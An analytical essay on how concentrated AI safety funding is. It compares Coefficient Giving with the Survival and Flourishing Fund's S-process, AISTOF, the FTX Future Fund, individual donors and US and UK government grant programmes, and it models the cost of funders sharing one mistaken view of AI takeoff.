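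Scott Alexander, who has sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that grantmaking was so hard to staff. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He wrote that the fund's temporary recruits spend a month or two looking into such groups, then give them millions of dollars, largely on the basis of common sense. He argued that either this works, in which case Coefficient Giving could do the same, or the fund is doing harm and should stop.

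Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might be trying to limit its dependence on Coefficient Giving, have only recently found a use for more money, or be waiting in a queue for review. Some groups could do good with extra money, but not enough to meet his team's standard. Much of a new grantmaker's time would go into starting new organisations rather than answering applications.

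This seems right about Coefficient Giving's own methods, but it means that the shortage depends partly on those methods. A second funder that mostly supported established groups could operate with fewer and less experienced people. Muehlhauser said that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university, though a reader noted that his examples had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

Recruiting from the same small pool also makes a new funder less useful as a hedge. Hazell was about to join the Astralis Foundation to work on its grantmaking strategy. He may well disagree with his former colleagues about takeoff, but a funder staffed mainly by people with his background would start with much of Coefficient Giving's outlook. A second funder that controls half the money reduces the variance of the field's error by only 10% if its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first funder's,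 compared with 40% if the correlation is 0.2.

Lewars replies that plenty of capable people work outside effective altruism, and points to the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Many of them know how to judge a manager, read a budget and tell when a project is failing, all of which an AI safety funder needs. Few will have a considered view of takeoff, so they would have to learn about it, quite possibly from the same researchers who advise everyone else. A team that mixes people from inside and outside effective altruism is more promising than one drawn from only one of those groups.

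He also argues that one institution can't grow fast enough to handle the money that may be coming, because he doubts that any large organisation can more than double its giving in a year. But Coefficient Giving's AI commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. Although the organisation as a whole is growing more slowly and tripling again would be harder, limits on its growth aren't yet a strong reason to set up a rival.

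The shortage of staff is a serious objection to a second large funder that would rely on creating new organisations, as Coefficient Giving increasingly does. It matters less for small donors who choose grants in their spare time, because the big funders would not have hired the people doing this work anyway.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some projects meant to make AI safer could make things worse. A research group might publish a technique that mainly helps companies build more powerful systems, or a clumsy campaign might turn a political party against regulation. If any one funder can pay for such a project alone, the most optimistic funder decides whether it goes ahead.

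Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who want only the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on personal judgement alone, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the related winner's curse at auctions, where the winner is the person who valued the item most, and so quite possibly the one who overestimated it.

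Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly backing a certain harmful project, and the funders' errors are independent. With five funders, the chance that at least one backs it is 23% (1 − 0.95^5). With fifteen, it is 54%. But having more funders also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 50% chance of rejecting a good project, the chance that all five reject it is only 3%.

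The last column of this table compares the two effects, assuming that harmful and good proposals are equally common. Each figure is a multiple of a good project's benefit. If a harmful project does more damage than that, adding the last funder does more harm than good.

| Number of funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money | Limit on damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
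| 2 | 10% | 75% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 14% | 88% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | 0.8 |
| 15 | 54% | almost 100% | 0.001 |

The second funder raises the good project's chance of funding by 25 percentage points and the harmful one's by about 5, so it is worth having unless the harm is more than five times the benefit. By the fifteenth, nearly every good project already has a backer, and another funder helps almost only harmful ones. The curse is therefore mainly an argument against having a large number of funders. But for projects that could do enormous damage, even the first row, with a single funder, is worrying. If the harm would be a hundred times the benefit, a lone funder who backs harmful projects 5% of the time shouldn't fund projects of this kind without much better checks.

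As with errors about takeoff, the risk depends on how independent the funders' judgements are. Suppose that all five funders share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise. Compared with full independence, the harmful project's chance of being funded falls from 23% to 14%, and the good project's from 97% to 73%. The last two objections therefore can't both apply at full strength. If new funders would hire the same people and think the same way, they would add little diversity, but they would also add little to the unilateralist's curse.

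A project's size also limits how many funders could support it alone. A small donor can pay for a misguided pamphlet or a risky paper, but only a handful of institutions could single-handedly fund a research organisation that costs $35 million a year.

### Comparing notes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people who could act alone to give weight to what the others think. These people might discuss the plan before anyone acts, adopt a group procedure such as a vote, or defer to the general opinion. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend putting one person in charge. A funder who notices that everyone else has turned a project down can treat the refusals as evidence against it, much as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her own estimate of an item's value.

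Suppose five independent funders agree that none of them will back a potentially harmful project unless at least one of the others would too. A project that is in fact harmful then gets funded 2.3% of the time, and a good one 81% of the time. A single funder does worse on both counts, backing the harmful project 5% of the time and the good one 50%. With fifteen funders and a rule that at least three must be in favour, the harmful project gets funded 3.6% of the time and the good one over 99%. These results assume that the funders' errors are independent, and if all the funders think alike, the rule achieves nothing.

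The rule would be bad for ordinary grants. A funder who prepares for a takeoff that nobody else expects will often be the only supporter of its best projects, so conforming as a general habit would lose the main advantage of having different funders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that historical experience doesn't clearly support their principle. The rule makes most sense for projects whose harm would fall on everyone and be hard to undo.

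Lewars draws on the paper's remedies in his reply. He argues that the curse supports having a handful of large professional funders instead of hundreds, but not having only one. He expects fewer than fifteen institutions that could rival Coefficient Giving, and thinks funders who compare notes are hardly acting unilaterally. A lone funder has no equal to talk it out of a mistake. He is right that one funder can err badly. A reader of Muehlhauser's post called Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI fairly terrible in hindsight, though others might defend it for the board seat that came with it. But fifteen independent funders would still back the harmful project more often than not, so Lewars's argument works only if the funders do compare notes.

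Funders currently share what they know about applicants imperfectly. Muehlhauser wrote that he had specific information that made him doubt some of the groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. He wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choices. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund why it had passed over particular applicants. Some of that information is probably confidential, but a funder can say that it has a serious concern without giving the source. Otherwise, another funder may make a grant that the first was right to decline.

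### Duplicated grants and overheads

Grants are also harder to coordinate when there are several funders. Two funders may each give a large grant to the same organisation, leaving it with more money than it can use while another has too little. Even people who know each other may not hear about a grant promptly. Muehlhauser suggested, for example, that some of the groups Alexander thought underfunded might recently have had a large grant approved. To avoid such mistakes, funders have to spend time telling one another about their plans.

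Applying to several funders also takes up grantees' time. Suppose an application takes one employee two weeks and a group has to apply to five funders every year. Those ten weeks are over 6% of a three-person group's working time, but only 0.4% of a fifty-person group's. If one funder covered the whole budget, the small group could spend eight of those weeks on research. On the other hand, a small group with five possible funders is less likely to close because one grantmaker was too busy to read its proposal.

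Economies of scale are harder to measure. In his letter, Berger compares Coefficient Giving with other philanthropies of about its size and finds it unusual in that, per employee, it both moves more money and makes many grants. The few that move far more money per employee tend to pass it to other grantmakers. He doubts that this saves much, because somebody still has to pay the staff who choose the final grants.

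A rough calculation suggests that the extra salaries matter little at a large scale. If a second funder employed 70 people at $300,000 each, they would cost $21 million a year, or about 2% of a $1 billion budget. On nearly any of the earlier assumptions, the field would lose more than that from a badly one-sided takeoff portfolio. For a fund that gives away $3 million a year, two such employees would cost as much as a fifth of its grants. Lewars broadly agrees, and thinks small funds should generally grow or merge. He considers dividing the money a defensible alternative once a funder gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and essential once it gives billions, though he says he hasn't developed a proper model of this. His own global health fund gives about $3 million a year, which he considers too little to support even one of the larger groups in its field.

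Large funders can also be inefficient. A process designed for $100 million grants is usually too slow for a new group that needs $100,000 before its savings run out. Lewars describes small organisations waiting a long time for GiveWell to evaluate them, and he would prefer a series of funders, each suited to grants of a certain size. Small and large funds would then seldom investigate the same application.

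In 2006 Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building a rival of similar size, avoiding the cost of a second staff. He has since left the foundation out of his estate plans, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentration were the main reason. But when Buffett changed his mind, there was no second institution ready to take the money.

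Funders can reduce most of these drawbacks without merging. They can accept one another's application forms, share legal and financial checks, and announce large grants as soon as they approve them. Sharing such facts saves everyone work. If funders also share verdicts on whether a project will matter in a fast takeoff, they save more work but lose the independent judgement that was the reason for having another funder.

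## Smaller foundations, pooled funds and individual donors

Several other funders work alongside Coefficient Giving, and any of them could in principle correct a mistaken view of takeoff. Whether they would depends on who picks their grants and whether they can fund work that Good Ventures won't. In the table, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures come from the fund itself and cover all causes. The figures for Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) come from Manifund and cover AI safety only.

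| Funder | Source of the money | Who chooses the grants | Latest annual sums ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Dustin Moskovitz | Temporary recommenders, twelve of them in 2025 | 35 in 2025; 63 in the 2026 main round |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors | Its staff, or donors they advise | 60 in 2025; 200 expected in 2026 |
| AISTOF | Several donors | Its own managers | 15 in 2025; 40 expected in 2026 |
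| Future of Life Institute | Largely a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | Its staff | Reportedly about 30 in 2025 |
| Navigation Fund | Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur | Its staff | No separate figure |
| Manifund | Donors who back regrantors or projects | Individual regrantors and donors | No separate figure |

None of the six seems to have published its odds of a fast or slow takeoff, so outsiders have to guess from who chooses the grants and what they fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides the most evidence. Its 2025 recommenders included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, where people tend to expect a sudden takeoff. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd among the previous year's recommenders. The largest grant listed for 2025, $2.0 million, went to the AI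 Futures Project, best known for a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year. But the fund's portfolio covers a wider range of futures than one takeoff view would suggest. In 2026 it also planned to spend $2–4 million on human self-enhancement, including higher intelligence, which would probably take decades to matter.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns publicly for limits on AI development. Good Ventures would probably find such campaigns hard to support, because it has been wary of work that uses up its leaders' attention and political influence. The Navigation Fund has backed the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works in a field that Good Ventures left in 2024. This shows that the fund is willing to support work that Good Ventures won't, though the example is unrelated to takeoff.

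These funders overlap. McCaleb co-funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2021 round (*The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*), and the Future of Life Institute was a co-funder in 2023. In the second round of 2023, the institute gave a total of $1.5 million to just four groups, three of which worked on policy.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates most of its money by a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A round goes roughly like this:

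1. Tallinn picks the recommenders. In one 2021 round he looked for a variety of perspectives, mixed new people with old hands, and left part of the choice to chance.
2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve can fall or stay level but never rise. In 2021 three numbers fixed it: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between.
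3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar.
4. The recommenders discuss applicants, voting on which discussions to have, and revise their curves until the last meeting.
5. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) goes to the applicant where that recommender thinks it would do the most good, given what the applicant has already received.
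6. The funder makes final adjustments, and can refuse any recommendation.

Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each. Three applicants can each use up to $150,000, and for any one applicant, every dollar up to that limit is equally useful. Anna expects a fast takeoff. She values a dollar at 10 for an emergency plan, 6 for general research and 0 for a training programme. Ben and Carla expect a slow takeoff, and value a dollar at 8 for the training programme, 6 for general research and 0 for the emergency plan.

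When they take turns, Anna's whole $100,000 goes to the emergency plan. Ben and Carla fully fund the training programme with $150,000 and put their remaining $50,000 into general research. If the algorithm averaged their values instead, general research would score 6, the training programme 5.3 and the emergency plan 3.3. Research and training would each get $150,000, leaving nothing for the emergency plan.

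So taking turns preserves disagreement among recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) says that the system tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a simulated recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves were an average of everyone's (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended, about 10%. The twelve human recommenders were split into three tracks: a main track of six, a "freedom" track of three concerned with concentrations of authority, and a "fairness" track of three concerned with empowering the disempowered. Averaging evidently favours groups that many recommenders like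 moderately. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $676,000 from the simulated recommender and $243,000 from the three tracks combined. PIBBSS, a research group that applies ideas from biology and social science to AI, got $1,002,000 from the freedom track, $12,000 from the main track and nothing from the simulated recommender.

MIRI received $1,561,000 from the freedom track and $46,000 from the main track, an even more striking gap, though it may partly reflect the fund's conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules have barred recommenders from funding groups where they have a conflict, and MIRI's two leaders sat on the main track.

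The funder's own preferences also matter a great deal. On average, a freedom recommender directed $4.7 million, a main recommender $2.5 million and a fairness recommender $0.6 million. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to get $2–4 million each, but freedom got $14.0 million and fairness got $1.8 million. By the concentration index used earlier, the twelve recommenders were equivalent to at most about ten directing equal amounts, before allowing for shared errors. Funding decisions were still far more spread out among them than in the field as a whole.

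When applications for 2026 opened, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the only funder and expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds. Moskovitz later contributed $29 million, nearly doubling the main round. If he drew his own curves, he could send his share through the recommenders he trusted most, so the fund's independence from Good Ventures now depends partly on which recommenders he trusts.

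A system that needs only one enthusiast to fund a grant is also exposed to the unilateralist's curse. The fund lets recommenders publicly disown a grant they object to, and marks it with an asterisk. No grant received one in either 2023 round. An asterisk doesn't stop the grant, so the main protection is the discussion beforehand.

### Regranting and speed

A regrantor on Manifund can back a project without persuading a panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process usually takes six to eight months, so the fund also offers speculation grants, a form of regranting that usually gets money to the applicant within a month of approval. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the people who approve these grants.

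Applications now usually need a speculation grant to enter the main round. Only applications with one are guaranteed consideration, and over 95% of those evaluated in past rounds had received one. A proposal that addresses an unusual kind of takeoff therefore has to appeal to at least one of about 40 regrantors before any recommender is likely to see it. That isn't especially hard, but the regrantors have had an incentive to predict what the next panel will favour, so they are less independent of it than they appear.

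A regrantor's judgement sometimes overrides the panel's. The Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 in speculation grants when the 2025 recommenders settled on $289,000, and it kept the larger sum. Across the round, speculation grants exceeded the recommenders' figures by $0.59 million, under 2% of the round's total.

In late 2023 Tallinn also funded grants through two panels at once, those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which ran a similar process with different recommenders. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million and the fund $9.16 million, including the Future of Life Institute's share (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Only eleven organisations received recommendations from both. This small overlap is only limited evidence that a new panel makes different choices with the same donor, because the fund's panel saw Lightspeed's decisions first and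 adjusted for them. Lightspeed also made many small grants to individuals, whom the fund supports only through a sponsoring organisation. In a fair test, both panels would have scored the same applications separately.

Regranting is faster than the S-process, and regrantors face less pressure from colleagues when they decide. The S-process gives each recommender more evidence and avoids paying twice for the same work, but it also makes recommenders' opinions more alike, which is a drawback for a donor worried about a shared error. Both protect a minority view of takeoff better than a committee that has to agree, provided someone who holds that view gets a budget.

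### When AISTOF moved earlier

AISTOF's early support for technical safety research is the best-documented case of a useful second funder. Coefficient Giving welcomed that support in October 2025, when it admitted that it had been slow in the area itself.

A dominant funder has little reason to invent a mistake of this kind, so the admission is credible. AISTOF's funding let some researchers start work before Coefficient Giving was ready to pay them, and may have made some of their groups easier to expand once it was ready. Coefficient Giving didn't name the grants, so outsiders can't check how good they were.

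AISTOF was also too small to fill the gap. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose by $111 million between 2024 and 2025, while AISTOF gave about $15 million in total in 2025. A second funder of that size can keep some work going in a neglected area but can't fund the area fully.

The case is weaker evidence about takeoff. Coefficient Giving said it was slow to act on the view that technical research had become more valuable, which suggests that its staff held that view before its grants reflected it. Its technical team was very short of investigators at the time, so AISTOF may have helped because it had people free to make grants, rather than because it saw something Coefficient Giving had missed. If both funders had believed that takeoff would be slow, AISTOF's speed would not have protected against a fast one.

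### Can outside donors do two to five times better?

In the same post, Coefficient Giving claims that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. Marginal grants here are the last ones worth making, not Good Ventures' average grants. Coefficient Giving gave four reasons for this claim but published no calculation.

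One argument for giving is that the whole field is underfunded. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy spends about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety. This may be a good reason to give, but it can't explain why an outside donor's dollar would be worth more than Good Ventures' marginal dollar, because underfunding raises the value of both.

Good Ventures' restrictions on what it funds explain more, because they leave some of the best opportunities in the excluded areas open to other donors. With logarithmic returns, as in the earlier model, the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent, so an area with a quarter of the money it would otherwise have offers four times the usual return. Todd guessed that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had access to about a quarter of the available money, which implies a multiple of about four. His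 figure and Coefficient Giving's may both come from the same conversations among insiders, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

Many grantees also want a variety of donors. A conservative group gains credibility from conservative money, and a group working on European policy from European money. If a grantee has capped Good Ventures' share of its budget at half, it is tempting to count an outside gift as doubled by the matching dollar from Good Ventures, but that dollar would otherwise have gone to the foundation's marginal grant. If that grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the capped grantee does *v*, the outside gift adds:

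*v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

When *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. A grantee 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant gives a multiple of 2, and one three times as good gives 5. So caps can produce the whole claimed range, but only for grantees well above Good Ventures' margin.

Coefficient Giving's remaining reason is that other funders can correct its blind spots. That may well be true, but its staff can't count the value of opportunities they don't see when they estimate the value of those they recommend.

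This makes the lower half of the range plausible for late 2025, at least for donors free to give where Good Ventures wouldn't. The multiple has probably fallen since, because Good Ventures has reopened some of the areas it had left and other funders expect to give several times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If outside money in a neglected area doubles, a multiple of four falls to two.

The estimate also depends on the adviser's view of takeoff. Suppose a recommended grant would do 10 units of good in a slow takeoff and 1 in a fast one, while Good Ventures' marginal grant would do 2 in either. An adviser who gives slow takeoff an 80% chance will put the multiple at 4.1. If a well-informed estimate of that chance would be 30%, the multiple should be about 1.9. A donor who accepts the advice because of the 4.1 figure is also relying on the adviser's 80% estimate.

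A donor can add a lot of money without adding much independence. In 2025 the field was about as concentrated as if it had 1.8 equal funders, counted by who decides where the money goes. If new donors had given another $100 million and closely followed Coefficient Giving's advice, that number would have fallen to 1.7. If one new funder had given the same sum on its own judgement, it would have risen to 2.4. The advised donors would still have made the field less dependent on Good Ventures' preferences, by funding conservative groups and others that Good Ventures avoids, but they would not have protected it against an error shared by the people advising them.

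A donor who wants advice from elsewhere can go to Longview or AISTOF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes recommendations that go beyond what Tallinn pays for, most recently in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Donors will learn more by consulting two of these sources and looking hardest at the grants on which they disagree than by following only one.

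### The FTX Future Fund

A large new funder, the FTX Future Fund, once seemed to solve the field's problem of concentrated funding. It opened in February 2022 and said it might give away as much as $1 billion that year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across all its causes. By August its commitments to AI safety had reached about $32 million, more than a quarter of what the field's four main philanthropic funders provided in 2022.

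It also experimented with ways of giving, and brought many new people into grantmaking by giving budgets to many regrantors and taking applications from almost anyone. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned. Grantees who had hired people or signed leases because the fund had promised them money had to find other funding or make cuts, and those who had been paid worried that FTX's creditors might want the money back.

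The field had a second large funder for nine months. After that, it depended on Open Philanthropy more than one would have inferred from the year's grant totals. A grantee that replaces half of a steady grant with money from an unstable source looks more diversified, but its funding may be less secure.

The fund's outlook was also not clearly independent of Open Philanthropy's. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had been a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, and many of its regrantors came from effective altruism. The fund made different grants because it was faster and more willing to take risks, but its staff had formed their views of AI in much the same circles. There is little reason to think that their errors about takeoff would have been independent of Open Philanthropy's.

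The Survival and Flourishing Fund has lasted longer, but its giving also varies from year to year. The rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* total $18 million for 2022, $42 million for 2023 (including Lightspeed's grants) and $24 million for 2024. Grantees would do well to save in a generous year, whoever the funder is.

### What individual donors can do

Some people in AI safety want more individuals to give quickly and on their own judgement. Good projects often wait three to six months for an institution to decide, and a new group may run out of money first, whereas an individual can decide in a week. Individuals can also tolerate failures that would embarrass an institution. If they differ in what they expect to happen, together they may fund work on scenarios that a large funder neglects.

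*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives an example of the delay. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for AI safety research, asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million. He described six-month grant cycles with no contact in between, during which he lived on his savings. Coefficient Giving turned him down. AI companies then released features similar to his, so the refusal may have been right, but a quicker answer would have used up less of his savings.

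Small donors would struggle to replace a large funder. Matching the $409 million that Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety in 2025 would take 40,900 people giving $10,000 each. By one rough estimate, effective altruism has about 10,000 members, who would each have to give about $41,000. Even a single organisation can need more than small donors are likely to provide. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's 2024 tax filing shows expenses of $2.9 million and revenue of only $22,060, down from $10 million the year before. Redwood drew on its savings to cover the gap. In principle, 290 donors giving $10,000 each could have covered that year's expenses, but matching its current grant from Coefficient Giving, worth $35 million or more a year, would take at least 3,500.

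Individual donors can be useful without replacing a large funder. A gift of $50,000 can keep a founder going for several months, and proponents argue that large funders will expand whatever small donors have started. This plan suits projects that a large funder would like once it saw them working, but is much less useful for a project that assumes a takeoff the large funder considers unlikely. Such a project may survive its first year on small gifts and then need $2 million, which only the funder whose view it was supposed to hedge against can provide. Small donors who want to prepare for a neglected kind of takeoff would therefore do better to choose work that is useful at a small scale, such as a written emergency plan, or to find a mid-sized funder who will take over.

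Political giving suits individuals better. For someone who saves 35 cents of tax on each deductible dollar, a $10,000 gift to an ordinary charity costs $6,500, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group costs the full $10,000. Some donors are unwilling to pay the difference, so those who are willing can be unusually valuable. US law also caps direct gifts to a candidate for Congress at about $7,000 per donor in an election cycle, so a billionaire can give a candidate no more than any other donor can, and a thousand donors can together give $7 million. A billionaire can still spend unlimited sums on independent advertising, which reduces this advantage.

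Matching offers give small donors more influence over where larger sums go. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $9.7 million, 28% of the round, as pledges that recipients can collect only by raising money elsewhere. The fund's algorithm favoured applicants who accepted these terms. Most of MIRI's $1.6 million was pledged on these terms, so its supporters determined how much of the money it would receive. But small donors could direct matching money only to groups that the recommenders had already picked. A donor who gives wherever the match is most generous still relies on the fund's judgement, though at least not on Coefficient Giving's.

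## Government grant programmes

Government grants can offer some protection against an error that philanthropic funders share, because governments can pay for safety research without consulting wealthy donors or their advisers. That protection is limited because the two largest programmes in the table also took money from Open Philanthropy or AI companies, and because the way governments award grants suits some kinds of takeoff better than others.

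| Programme | Total money | Largest grant | From opening the call to a decision | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20m, including $5m from Open Philanthropy | $1.5m | About 9 months, as planned | Archived |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | £4m at most | £200,000 | No figure | Closed |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | No figure | £200,000 | 12 weeks, as promised | Closed |
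| Alignment Project (UK) | £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI | £1m | 14–16 weeks planned; almost 7 months to the announcement | Closed, with a similar round unlikely in 2026 |

### Three British schemes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government's science department, has run all three British schemes. The first, the systemic safety grants scheme, pays for research on protecting the hospitals, courts and networks that use AI, rather than on the AI models. The government announced the grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and applications closed that November after a six-week call, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024).

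UK Research and Innovation, the main state funder of British science, led the selection of projects. According to *Strengthening AI Resilience*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 to run for a year. One project studies how to investigate accidents involving AI, and another studies the use of AI agents in judicial decisions.

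The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants for research on AI misuse, cyber-attacks and safeguards. The science department, DSIT (2025), promised to announce the winners within 12 weeks. The schedule in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* allowed two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two for writing a full proposal with help from the institute's staff, and four for the decision. The fund closed to applicants on 1 August 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025).

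The Alignment Project is much larger and closer to the subject of takeoff. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Under the timetable in the official call, *The Alignment Project*, applicants had six weeks to submit a short expression of interest, and AISI had one week to sift the submissions. Applicants who passed this stage had four weeks to write a full application with a research sponsor from AISI. Decisions were due between 5 and 19 November.

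The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 winners became public in February 2026, about three months after the planned decision date, though applicants may have heard earlier. By then, new partners had raised total funding to £27 million.

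The AI Security Institute (AISI) at first expected to open another round in summer 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grant schemes. One of the Alignment Project's backers, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also has its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes have also joined the project.

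### Open Philanthropy's part in the American programme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, described its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme as a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the programme, a quarter of the planned $20 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats this as a case of the dominant private funder also helping to pay for the public programme.

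Under the rules in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. An NSF programme officer picked the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe, read the proposals and see the reviews without the reviewers' names. Their employees couldn't take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

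This arrangement is the reverse of a donor following Coefficient Giving's advice, because Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and let NSF choose the grants. NSF should be credited with $15 million as a source of money, but it can count as the independent decision-maker for nearly all $20 million.

NSF's partners could influence the programme's subject before anyone applied. NSF wrote that the programme built on goals it shared with its two partners. The programme's list of dangers included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a worry much more typical of AI safety researchers than of engineers. It also invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models, which Open Philanthropy was funding elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell which of the three bodies suggested what.

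The winners don't look much like Open Philanthropy's other grantees, though. NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, mostly for work on robots, self-driving vehicles, power systems and the theory behind them. Only two seem to have been mainly about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The reviewers evidently used their own judgement, but much of the work they chose hardly depends on takeoff. Helping a self-driving car cope with unusual roads, for example, does little to prepare anyone for superintelligence.

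### Who pays for the Alignment Project, and who advises it

The AI Security Institute lists sixteen backers for the Alignment Project. The philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on the list. By this measure, the project is more separate from the dominant funder than the NSF programme was.

AISI's programme is less separate from AI companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back it. OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21% of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it contributed because it wants to support approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. AISI's announcement doesn't give the other backers' contributions, so the government's share could be any figure below 79%. AISI manages the selection, and there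 is no sign that a company vetoed a project. Still, the programme depends partly on company money and would be hard to repeat if the companies lost interest.

The advisers come from a wider range of fields than most philanthropic grantmakers. The seven include two cognitive scientists and two theoretical computer scientists who favour provable guarantees. But one adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees. Another, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. The advisers guide the project's direction, while separate reviewers and a board assessed the proposals, so Bengio's role doesn't mean that he had a say in the award. Still, some of the same people help to define the field's problems and receive money to solve them.

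Other grants went to people with no obvious tie to that circle. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. Researchers like these may bring evidence about AI that Coefficient Giving's staff and usual grantees lack, and that diversity would reduce a shared error.

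Keeping AISI's grantees in the field may still depend on Coefficient Giving. AISI's former chief scientist founded Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as its only initial funder. The grant is $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At October 2026 exchange rates, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, so the grant is more than four times as large. Resolution also plans to spend a small part of it on alignment research elsewhere. A mathematician whose AISI grant runs out in a year with no second round could well end up applying to Resolution.

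The systemic safety grants had the most independent selection of the four schemes. Their reviewers were recruited through the usual channels of British science, and the announcement named no philanthropic partner. They also fund the work least related to takeoff. The Alignment Project, which is about AI more powerful than any that exists today, needed reviewers who understand the subject, and many of those people already know one another.

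### What the calls assume about takeoff

None of these calls states how long takeoff will last or how likely a fast one is. NSF wrote that AI systems were rapidly growing and acquiring new abilities. AISI wrote for the Alignment Project that today's methods were probably insufficient for future systems, but didn't say when it expected those systems to arrive. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* came closest to giving a view on timing, because the institute wanted research to begin before companies deployed more advanced models.

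The Alignment Project's research goals would suit either kind of takeoff. According to *Our priority research areas*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), projects should help either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or to design systems that don't attempt them. Some work on the first goal can be ready soon, while much of the theory behind the second will take longer. AISI didn't set a split between the two goals, so the balance depended on who applied and how good their proposals were.

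A programme like this isn't based on a view of takeoff that could correct Coefficient Giving's, but it can still help by accident. In the earlier model, if fast and slow takeoff are equally likely and the field spends 90% of its money on fast takeoff, the error does as much harm as losing 40% of the budget. Suppose a public programme then supplies a tenth of the combined money, and its grants happen to split equally between the two. The share spent on fast takeoff falls to 86%, and the harm falls to the equivalent of losing 31% of the budget.

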